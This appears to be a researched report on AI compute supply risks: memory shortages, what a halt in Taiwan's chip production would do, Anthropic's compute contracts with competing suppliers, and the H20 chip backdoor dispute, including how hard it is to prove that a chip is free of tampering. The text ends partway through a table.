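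The shortage will probably last through 2027 unless demand falls, because most factories started now will open too late to help. The forecasts for 2030 are much less certain. They assume that AI companies will keep increasing their spending after several years of plant openings, and the memory industry has misjudged demand over shorter periods.

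## Taiwan: what a halt in chip production would do

Shortages of packaging and memory have slowed the growth of the world's AI compute since 2024. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would stop most of that growth, because nearly every leading AI chip is fabricated or packaged there. Chips already in data centers would keep running, so the damage would build up over months and years. Two earthquakes and a war in the Middle East since 2024 disrupted Taiwan's production for days at most, but a blockade would be much harder to work around.

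### What Taiwan makes and what Arizona makes

TSMC's first Arizona plant is its only one outside Taiwan that can make processors for current AI chips. It has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC originally planned for the plant to make 20,000 wafers a month, which would be about 9% of the world's supply of 5-nanometer-class wafers (including 4-nanometer) at the end of 2025.

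Even a plant of that size could matter a great deal for AI, because AI chips use only about a tenth of the world's advanced wafers. At 20 finished chips per wafer, it could make enough processors for 1.2 million of Nvidia's B300s a quarter, half as many as the world's memory supply allowed at the end of 2025. But the plant has other customers, and in 2026 it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple. Nvidia's Rubin chips need 3-nanometer wafers, which TSMC will make only in Taiwan until its second Arizona plant opens. 张 reports that in October TSMC moved that opening forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027. TSMC is increasing 2-nanometer production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan.

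Packaging is even more concentrated. All of TSMC's CoWoS packaging plants were in Taiwan in late 2025, according to I-Connect007. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that every Blackwell die made in Arizona was still sent to Taiwan for packaging in July 2026. Some Nvidia products, such as the RTX Pro 6000, don't need CoWoS, but the chips that train and serve the largest models do. A halt in Taiwan would therefore prevent the dies made in Arizona for those chips from being turned into finished products.

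### What earthquakes have cost

The April 2024 earthquake cost TSMC about 3 billion New Taiwan dollars (about $92 million) after insurance, according to the company's annual report. TSMC's equipment took three days to recover, according to SemiMedia. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on January 21, 2025 and its aftershocks cost the company about 5.3 billion New Taiwan dollars (roughly $160 million) after insurance, according to the same annual report.

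The January earthquake may have affected 10,000 to 20,000 wafers, according to TechSpot. That equals one and a half to three days of the world's output of 5-nanometer-class wafers at the end of 2025, although some were probably older types. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage but had to scrap some of the wafers. Normal production resumed within a few days (TrendForce, *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake*, 2025). TSMC's January revenue was still 36% higher than a year earlier.

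An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the plant, so about three months of output is in progress at any time. If an accident ruined all of it, the plant would finish no wafers for about three months, even if every machine restarted the next day.

### Power, helium and chemicals

Chip plants run day and night. Many steps take place in a vacuum or at a precisely controlled temperature, so even a brief loss of power can ruin the wafers inside a machine and force engineers to recalibrate it. Pumps and filters must also run constantly to keep dust out of the clean rooms.

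Helium carries heat away during etching, the step that removes material from the wafer to form the circuits. Chip plants blow it across the back of the wafer to keep the temperature even, and current processes have no viable replacement, according to Chan (2026) in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*. Plants also need imported chemicals, such as light-sensitive coatings for lithography and sulfuric acid for cleaning. Oil and gas refineries produce the sulfur for the acid, so a disruption to fuel supplies can also affect the acid supply.

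| Input | Stock |
|---|---|
| Natural gas | 11 days for all of Taiwan, rising to 14 from 2027 |
| Coal | 40 days for all of Taiwan |
| Helium | More than two months at TSMC |
| Other critical gases and materials | Three to six months at the memory maker Winbond |

The war in Iran tested several of these supplies at once. Qatar, which produces about 30% of the world's helium, stopped production on March 2, 2026 after Iranian drone attacks, and later strikes caused damage that will take years to repair. Spot prices doubled. Liquid helium is hard to store because its insulated shipping containers keep it cold for only 35 to 48 days. About 200 of these containers were stuck in the Middle East.

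Chip production continued anyway. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid almost every other buyer, because helium is a small part of their costs. In *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Petroni and Orru also credit long-term contracts and underground caverns that hold more helium than the industry uses in a year. Taiwan was less exposed than South Korea because it bought about 30% of its helium from Qatar, compared with 65% for South Korea, according to TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026).

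Natural gas was a greater danger. Gas provided nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and Ifri's *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) calculates that gas from Qatar alone accounted for about 16%. Taiwan found replacements. By early May it had had no power shortages and expected enough gas through September, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026).

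Helium and gas could still reach Taiwan from other countries in 2026. A blockade would stop those shipments too, and supplies stored in a cavern in Texas could not reach the island. Gas would run out first, but that might not stop the chip plants immediately. In *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026), Oxford Economics expects the grid to prioritize the plants at first, leaving households and other manufacturers to absorb the power shortage.

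TSMC uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Without gas, the other power stations would still produce about 52% of the normal supply. If TSMC kept its full 10%, everyone else, including its local suppliers and the homes of its staff, would have to manage on roughly 42% of the normal supply instead of 90%, less than half of what they normally use. The coal would run out after about 40 days at the normal rate of use, or sooner if coal plants ran harder to replace the gas.

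Taiwan plans to buy 25% of its liquefied gas from the United States by 2029, up from about 10% in 2025, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*. That would reduce its dependence on the Middle East but do little against a blockade of its own ports. An energy official told the Taipei Times (2026) that Taiwan would need to be able to import any strategic gas reserve even during hostilities with China.

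### Estimates of a blockade or war

The best-known estimates measure damage to the world economy, not to AI. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022) assumes a blockade that stops all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world, and estimates that this would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Companies that need Taiwanese chips would lose up to $1.6 trillion of revenue a year. The estimate leaves out sanctions and most knock-on effects, so the total damage could be larger. But lost revenue overstates lost output, because part of each company's revenue pays for goods from other companies.

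Bloomberg Economics estimated in *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024) that a war that drew in the United States would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cut world output by about 5% in the first year. Both figures combine the loss of chips with disrupted shipping, trade barriers and falling financial markets, so they don't show how much damage the loss of chips alone would do.

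Both estimates also predate most of the growth in AI spending. A new estimate would have to include the data centers now under construction, which would have buildings and power connections but no chips.

Both estimates are for a blockade that succeeds, and neither includes the likelihood of one. In *Lights Out?*, a 2025 series of war games by CSIS, Taiwan's natural gas ran out after about ten days without new deliveries, but the outcome depended on whether other countries sent escorted convoys. A partial blockade could also raise insurance and shipping costs without stopping production.

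### Whether dependence on TSMC deters an attack

Some people, including the journalist Craig Addison in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, argue that chips protect Taiwan. China and the United States both need Taiwan's plants, so China has a reason not to endanger them and the United States has a reason to defend them. China would also struggle to capture working plants. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would stop them operating, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad.

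*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China could not expect to capture them. Carrying out the threat would destroy Taiwan's most important industry, and China might not believe that Taiwan would do it.

The main objection to the idea that Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack is that China's claim to the island is political and older than TSMC. A government that already accepted the risk of war with the United States might also accept the loss of chips. China also has less to lose now that American export controls have cut it off from most of TSMC's advanced AI chips. A halt in production would hurt American AI developers far more than Chinese ones, which can still buy from Huawei. If China came to see AI as decisive for military power, it could even treat the greater harm to American developers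 as a reason to attack.

Chip plants in the United States would reduce the damage from a halt but could also give the country less reason to defend Taiwan. That effect should be small this decade, since the United States will still depend on Taiwan for packaging and the newest processors. On balance, dependence on TSMC probably makes an attack somewhat less attractive, but this conclusion relies on guesses about how Chinese leaders weigh economic losses against political aims.

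### Running the chips that already exist

A halt in chip production would affect AI compute by cutting the supply of new chips, not by removing those already in operation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. At that rate, two-thirds of the compute in operation a year from now doesn't exist yet. If the stock grows 2.6-fold instead, the share is 62%.

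After a halt, the stock of running chips would keep growing for a while, because some chips have been sold but not yet installed. By the earlier estimates, installing all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have increased the running stock by 25–67% over one or two quarters. Growth would then stop, and failures would slowly reduce the stock.

Meta published failure data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. As a yearly rate:

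(148 + 72) ÷ (16,384 × 54 / 365) = 9%

This figure is probably too high for permanent losses, since a restart or repair can fix some faults, but it is useful as a pessimistic case. The table starts from one unit of compute, after operators have installed the last chips.

| Years after growth stops | Stock without a halt | Stock with a halt | Share of the expected stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 30% |
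| 2 | 9 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.75 | 3% |

The missing growth matters much more than the failures. Even if no chip failed, the stock after one year would be only a third of what companies had expected. The later rows are less reliable because growth could slow even without a halt.

The first effect on an AI developer would be competition between users and researchers for compute. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for serving and 60 for research, close to the split in several of the earlier estimates. If the compute needed for serving doubles and 9% of the chips fail each year, research has about 39 units left after six months and 11 after a year. After 14 months, serving needs all the remaining compute. If demand triples each year instead, this happens after about nine months.

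The developer could reassign the chips within minutes. Large training runs would probably be disrupted first, because they need thousands of chips at once, while small experiments could continue on the remaining chips.

More efficient software would delay the squeeze on research. If the compute needed per answer halved each year while demand doubled, serving would need no more compute than before, and research would still have 51 units after a year. The developer could also raise prices, limit use or answer more questions with smaller models. These three options protect research but leave users worse off, and a company that depends on revenue may prefer to cut research.

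Wealthy developers could also bid for chips that other companies use, but one developer could grow only if another company gave up chips. A halt would probably concentrate compute in the companies that could pay the most, even as the total shrank.

### Plants abroad, other suppliers and stockpiles

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in the United States on 12 plants for advanced chips and packaging, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Most of the plants will open late in the decade or have no public opening date.

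| Plant | Product | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4-nanometer chips | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3-nanometer chips | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Japan, second | 3-nanometer chips | 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, third | 2-nanometer chips and their successor, A16 | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth | Not announced | No date; construction began in December 2026 |
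| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | No date; early construction began in 2026 |
| Amkor Arizona, first phase | Advanced packaging | 2027 or 2028 |

A chip plant can still be far from production when its building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona plant in 2025, about two years before production. Before then, it has to install the machines and get the line to produce working chips consistently, and customers have to test their designs on it. TSMC plans to start moving equipment into the third plant in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

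Chips also cost more to make abroad. TSMC expects its foreign plants to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years. That is $1.6–2.1 billion a quarter at the revenue it forecast for the last quarter of 2026. TSMC can afford this with a gross margin of about 66%, so time is a harder constraint than cost.

Packaging may come to the United States through Amkor, an American company that signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC in June, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports. Amkor has raised its planned investment in Arizona to about $12 billion because customers committed to more capacity than the first phase could provide. But construction of the second phase, with almost two-thirds of the clean-room space, will begin only in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029, according to Evertiq's *Amkor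 expands Arizona campus to $12 billion investment* (2026).

Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC for advanced processors. Samsung has plants in South Korea and signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla in 2025 to make an AI chip in Texas. Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona and does advanced packaging in New Mexico. A chip designed for TSMC would need a new design for either company, because each manufacturer's process has its own rules. The new design takes a year or longer, fabrication about three months and packaging about two. The first chips would therefore arrive about 17 months or more after a halt, even if the new supplier had spare capacity. Designers could shorten the delay by preparing a second version in advance, but they would pay for engineering work they might never use.

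Stockpiles would help sooner, but a reserve equal to three months of Nvidia's sales at the current rate would cost over $100 billion. It would also lose around 23% of its value each year, given Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective annually. The stored chips would sit unused while chips are in short supply. Chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 made up about a fifth of all those sold by the end of that year, so a reserve of that size could replace roughly two years of failures, but it couldn't keep the number of chips in use growing as companies expect.

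Companies could instead store processor dies outside Taiwan. That would cost much less, because memory accounts for most of a chip's component cost, but it would only work with enough packaging capacity outside Taiwan.

The main reason to think these remedies won't be enough this decade is that TSMC plans to build most of its new plants in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how Chiayi county is becoming one of the world's largest packaging centers. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that Taiwan would still have 47% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometers in 2032, down from 69% in 2022. TSMC has expanded its American plans a lot since then, but the largest additions have no production dates.

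Even a small amount of production abroad would make a large difference, however. If the world's stock of compute would normally triple in a year, planned production is twice the existing stock. Replacing the 9% that fails would take only 4.5% of that production. If plants abroad could supply 20% of it, the stock would grow by 31% in a year instead of shrinking. These plants would have to deliver finished chips, and Arizona can't do that for Nvidia's leading designs until Amkor or TSMC opens a packaging line there.

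## Anthropic's compute contracts: renting from competitors

Most AI developers rent compute from data center owners, so they can run short even when chip factories are working normally. Anthropic is the best-documented case. Its October 2026 prospectus and later amendments list about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and the buildings and electricity it needs. Several of the largest suppliers compete with Anthropic, and some also own part of it.

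### The main contracts

| Supplier | Amount | Term | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | A serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or late delivery for the part that is late |
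| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of leases | Five years | No exit terms reported |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | $45 billion | Six years | Failure to finance the site, which Nscale must make its best efforts to do |
| Lambda | $35 billion | Six years | Failure to lease the site, for nearly all of the amount |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract.

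The SpaceX agreements cost more per year but commit Anthropic to much less in total. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year. But the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay for four to six months from December, or $12–19 billion.

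The arrangement has grown quickly from its original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, also with 90 days' notice. At $2 per H100-hour, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, more than three times SpaceXAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX has probably added many chips since then and probably charges more than $2.

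The Broadcom figure comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest. Interest of 9–10% a year would explain the difference, so both figures may describe the same leases.

### Why the press totals differ

| Total | What it includes |
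|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's TPUs from 2028 to 2031 |
| About $800 billion | A rounded total from the first version of the prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed by November 2, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure in the amendment of November 10 |

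*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of unstarted leases on December 31, 2025, so Forlini can't be right to date the $417 billion to that day. By June 30, the commitments had risen to $265.6 billion and the unstarted leases to $321.4 billion. Anthropic added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after that.

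Those last three figures add up to $832 billion, which may be roughly how Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Downing arrived at about $800 billion. The measures overlap, so the sum is only a rough guide. Anthropic left the total blank until its first amendment, which gave the figure as $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

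Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031 out of its table of obligations. If the $895.4 billion figure also excludes that estimate, the combined total exceeds $1 trillion.

Anthropic may never pay all of the $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it, or 24%, is for arrangements that one side can already end or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding money, a site or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027. Anthropic would pay SpaceX alone more than that in two months, so most of its payments to SpaceX in that period must fall outside the $213.8 billion. The amount Anthropic could still avoid paying may therefore be larger than $213.8 billion.

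### If demand falls

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its largest compute bills are fixed. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The payments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

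Anthropic needs to grow to pay for this compute. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, and costs other than compute stayed at about $23 billion, excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations, Anthropic would lose about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion a year after that. The $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held in September would run out in early 2029. This estimate leaves out the money from its November share sale and any financing from suppliers, and it assumes that all the contracted capacity arrives.

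To break even from late 2027, Anthropic would need revenue of about $140 billion a year, roughly double the third-quarter rate. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the previous year, so that target isn't demanding. Anthropic could withstand slower growth, but two years without growth would be dangerous.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. Anthropic made most of its compute commitments after that, so his statement is weak evidence about them.

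Some obligations also last much longer than the hardware. The Broadcom leases run for five years, while some power and data center agreements run for 20. These include payments due even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, and uncapped fuel costs. Anthropic could still be paying for a gas plant in the 2040s, after replacing the chips several times.

If users leave, Anthropic can give the chips that served them to its researchers within minutes. The chips would still be useful, but research brings in no revenue until it leads to a better product.

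### If demand outruns supply

Anthropic says that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that it has underestimated its needs before.

Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and small errors in a growth forecast compound over that time. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If its compute needs grew at that rate, it would need ten times as much compute in 18 months. At 30% a quarter, it would need just under five times as much, so an order based on the higher rate would be about twice as large as necessary.

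When Anthropic orders too little compute, it makes up the shortfall with expensive short-term purchases. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. The total bill rose $4.3 billion from the second quarter, so short-term purchases could account for the entire increase.

Anthropic hasn't published how much more it pays for short-term compute than for compute under its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute costs 50% more, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts. The $1.7 billion saving would have turned the quarter's $567 million operating loss into a profit. Anthropic would also have made a profit without the $2.0 billion donation-matching charge included in that loss.

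SpaceX may have supplied most of the short-term compute. It reported revenue of $5.03 billion from a single unnamed customer that quarter, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this nearly matches Anthropic's $5.0 billion, although neither company connects the two figures. If both figures refer to the same payments, about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter went to a competitor that can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

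### Suppliers as competitors, investors and customers

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". These companies need the same chips for their own AI products, and they can see how much compute Anthropic orders, which could help them compete with it. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models.

Some of the money that Anthropic pays its suppliers comes from the suppliers themselves:

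- Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. It offers up to $20 billion more through 2030, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other compute contracts.
- Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an April agreement. It offers another $15 billion in three equal parts, each available once the capacity under its contracts with Anthropic reaches a milestone.
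- Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its chips.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the Broadcom notes carry 9% interest a year. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

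These arrangements reduce the cash Anthropic needs while it is growing, but they offer less protection in a downturn. Google can delay the part of its financing that depends on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose access to it when sales are weak. Amazon's financing depends on how quickly capacity arrives, so a late data center would delay both the compute and the money.

The investments also give suppliers a reason to treat Anthropic well. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of everything Amazon's cloud customers have committed to spend in the future, so Amazon would lose a lot if Anthropic failed.

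A supplier is therefore unlikely to cut Anthropic off. It is more likely to install scarce chips for its own products first and deliver Anthropic's share a few months late. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel capacity that hasn't arrived, which saves money but doesn't replace the missing compute.

These relationships are hard to check from outside. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 separate ties, only four of which both sides name. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai.

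### Four types of chip

Anthropic's main defense is software that lets it run its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. The software assigns work to the different chips, and Anthropic says it took years to build.

To move a model to a different type of chip, engineers need low-level code for the new chip and a new way to divide the model among chips with different memory and links. They also have to check that small differences in rounding don't make the answers worse. Anthropic can then serve users from separate copies of the model on different types of chip. A large training run is harder to divide because its chips work in lockstep.

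The software protects Anthropic against some problems much better than others:

| Problem | Does switching chip types help? |
|---|---|
| One cloud company delays capacity or wants a higher price | Yes, if another has room |
| One chip design has a fault | Yes, if enough other chips are available |
| One designer gets too little packaging capacity | Yes for Anthropic, if the capacity goes to a designer it also uses |
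| High-bandwidth memory runs short | Very little, since all four types need it |
| TSMC stops production | No, since all four designers depend on it |

A shortage of packaging or memory across the whole industry affects all four designers, although the one with the best contracts suffers less.

The software also can't create spare capacity. If Anthropic is already short of compute, moving work from Trainium to TPUs displaces other work there, possibly research. Being able to switch does give Anthropic more bargaining power over new contracts, which may be the main benefit.

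### Leased data centers

The second defense is Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in data centers that partners operate for it. The first site opened in 2026. Anthropic reserves the building and power early and orders most of the chips later, when it has a better idea of how many it needs.

Waiting to order chips lowers the risk of ordering too many, but it is a poor strategy when other buyers have already reserved much of the memory and packaging. A company with an empty data center and no chip order could wait a long time for chips. The Broadcom leases reduce the risk of delay for the chips they cover.

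Anthropic Direct also only partly reduces Anthropic's dependence on competitors. The chips leased from Broadcom are probably Google's TPUs, so Anthropic would still need Google's chips for this capacity, though not its data centers. Anthropic also still relies on leases. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with $321.4 billion of signed leases that hadn't started.

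### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI is in a similar position, since its largest compute supplier, Microsoft, also sells products based on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is trying to secure supply further up the supply chain through its inference chip and its reported agreements for memory wafers. It has published less detail about its contract terms than Anthropic has, so it isn't clear which company could more easily reduce its commitments.

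SpaceX uses its large data centers both to train its Grok models and to serve outside customers. If it wants more compute for Grok, it can end the Anthropic agreements and use the machines itself. But the unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. If that customer is Anthropic, SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue by taking the chips back, and it would lose the same revenue if Anthropic found cheaper capacity and left.

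Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, because the contract is expensive and easy to end. That seems right if the replacement capacity arrives on time, but much of that capacity depends on smaller companies.

### The finances of smaller cloud companies

Specialist cloud companies, often called neoclouds, borrow money to buy chips and repay it with what customers pay under their contracts, so lenders rely heavily on customers' promises to pay. In its November amendment, Anthropic added a warning that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing. If financing becomes scarce or expensive, those suppliers may deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing.

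*Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nscale, a two-year-old London company, will supply about 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia. Shortly before the deal, Nscale had $51 billion of contracted revenue but had earned only about $100 million in a recent quarter.

The full West Virginia campus will have about 1.35 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $71 billion, including a power plant. Anthropic's part would cost about $24 billion if costs are proportional to power. Anthropic's payments of $7.5 billion a year could cover that within the six-year term, even after substantial running costs and interest, but Nscale has to raise the money first. In September it filed to sell shares to the public, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Microsoft signed a letter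 of intent for the same site in March but withdrew over the summer.

Anthropic's contract with Nvidia-backed Lambda is for a site in Texas that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency mining company, is developing, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). If Lambda doesn't secure the lease on the site, Anthropic's commitment falls by $34.9 billion. Together, the Nscale and Lambda contracts are worth about $80 billion.

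On October 25, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centers had almost no access to debt markets. He predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. SpaceX sells the same service and would benefit if customers believed him, so his claims aren't strong evidence. Anthropic's warning is better evidence that the risk is real, but companies routinely list risks that never materialize.

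Larger suppliers can face delays too. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. A developer with a Microsoft contract may therefore depend on a neocloud without having chosen one.

If a neocloud fails before delivering anything, Anthropic generally loses the capacity but not the money. The timing could still be a problem, because SpaceX can give notice from January 2027, while Nscale's first chips for Anthropic aren't expected to start running until late that year. If SpaceX leaves in the spring and Nscale is delayed, Anthropic would have to buy more short-term compute, with one fewer large seller to buy it from.

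## The H20 dispute and the security of shared AI hardware

A company that runs its models on someone else's chips has to trust the people who design, build and maintain those chips. In the summer of 2025, China's government said it did not trust Nvidia's H20, the chip made for the Chinese market. It suspected that the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way to access or control a device. Nvidia denied this, and neither side published evidence that could settle the matter.

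China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31 and asked for an explanation and proof (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

According to TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The experts' claim may trace back to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, who told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking. Independent experts agreed with him. But the presence of parts that could support tracking is weak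 evidence that the chips contain a hidden tracker.

In August, an account affiliated with Chinese state television described several possible backdoors. In *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?*, Schneider and Zhang list a shutdown triggered by physical conditions, changes to the code that starts the chip, and weaknesses hidden in software updates. There was no sign that anyone had found any of these in an H20.

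Nvidia's public evidence was also weak. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* repeats the company's denial and argues that backdoors and kill switches would help hackers, but includes no results from an outside inspection. The newspaper People's Daily had demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

Reuters then reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips to catch smugglers. The report made China's general suspicion more reasonable, but it isn't evidence about the H20's design, because officials added the devices to selected shipments.

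The dispute ended commercially, and the regulator has published no technical finding. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. In *Nvidia reportedly halts production on its H20 AI chips*, published on August 22, Szkutak (2025) relayed a report that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20 after Beijing warned Chinese companies against buying it. A year later, Nvidia still assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

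Schneider and Zhang suggest that Chinese ministries had other reasons to criticize the chip, such as steering buyers to Huawei or getting a lower price from Nvidia. The warnings are therefore weak evidence about whether the H20 was safe.

### Why a buyer can hardly prove that a chip is clean

The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, whose processor has about 80 billion transistors. A buyer can test whether the chip does what it should, but a hidden function could activate only on one particular input. If the trigger were a single 64-bit number, trying every possible value at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

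A buyer can also cut the server off from the internet. A reader commenting on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) pointed out that a remote shutdown command wouldn't reach a chip in a data center that blocks outside connections. This is a good defense against remote control and leaks, but it doesn't help against a backdoor triggered by a date or a temperature.

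The most direct check for tampering is to take a chip apart, photograph its layers under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, tried this in 2023 on four older chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. All three they missed were in the most advanced chip, a 28-nanometer one, and AI processors have much finer circuits.

The method also destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a shipment of n chips contains k altered ones and the buyer inspects m, then:

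chance of missing them all ≈ (1 − m / n)^k

The buyer has to destroy about 295 of 10,000 chips for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip if 100 are altered, and about 2,600 if only ten are.

If the manufacturer is the suspect, as in the H20 dispute, examining one chip should be enough, because the backdoor would probably be in every chip. But the design files would then include the backdoor too, so the images would match them, and someone would have to work out what the circuits do to find it. Nvidia could let outside experts study its designs and firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device), which would reduce suspicion but not remove it.

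### Where someone could alter the hardware

| Stage | Possible change | Known or alleged case | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A hidden function in the plans | American and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and weakened its cipher machines | Independent review of every change to the design |
| Fabrication | Extra circuits on the silicon | University of Michigan researchers built a working test chip in 2016 | Comparing sample chips with the design |
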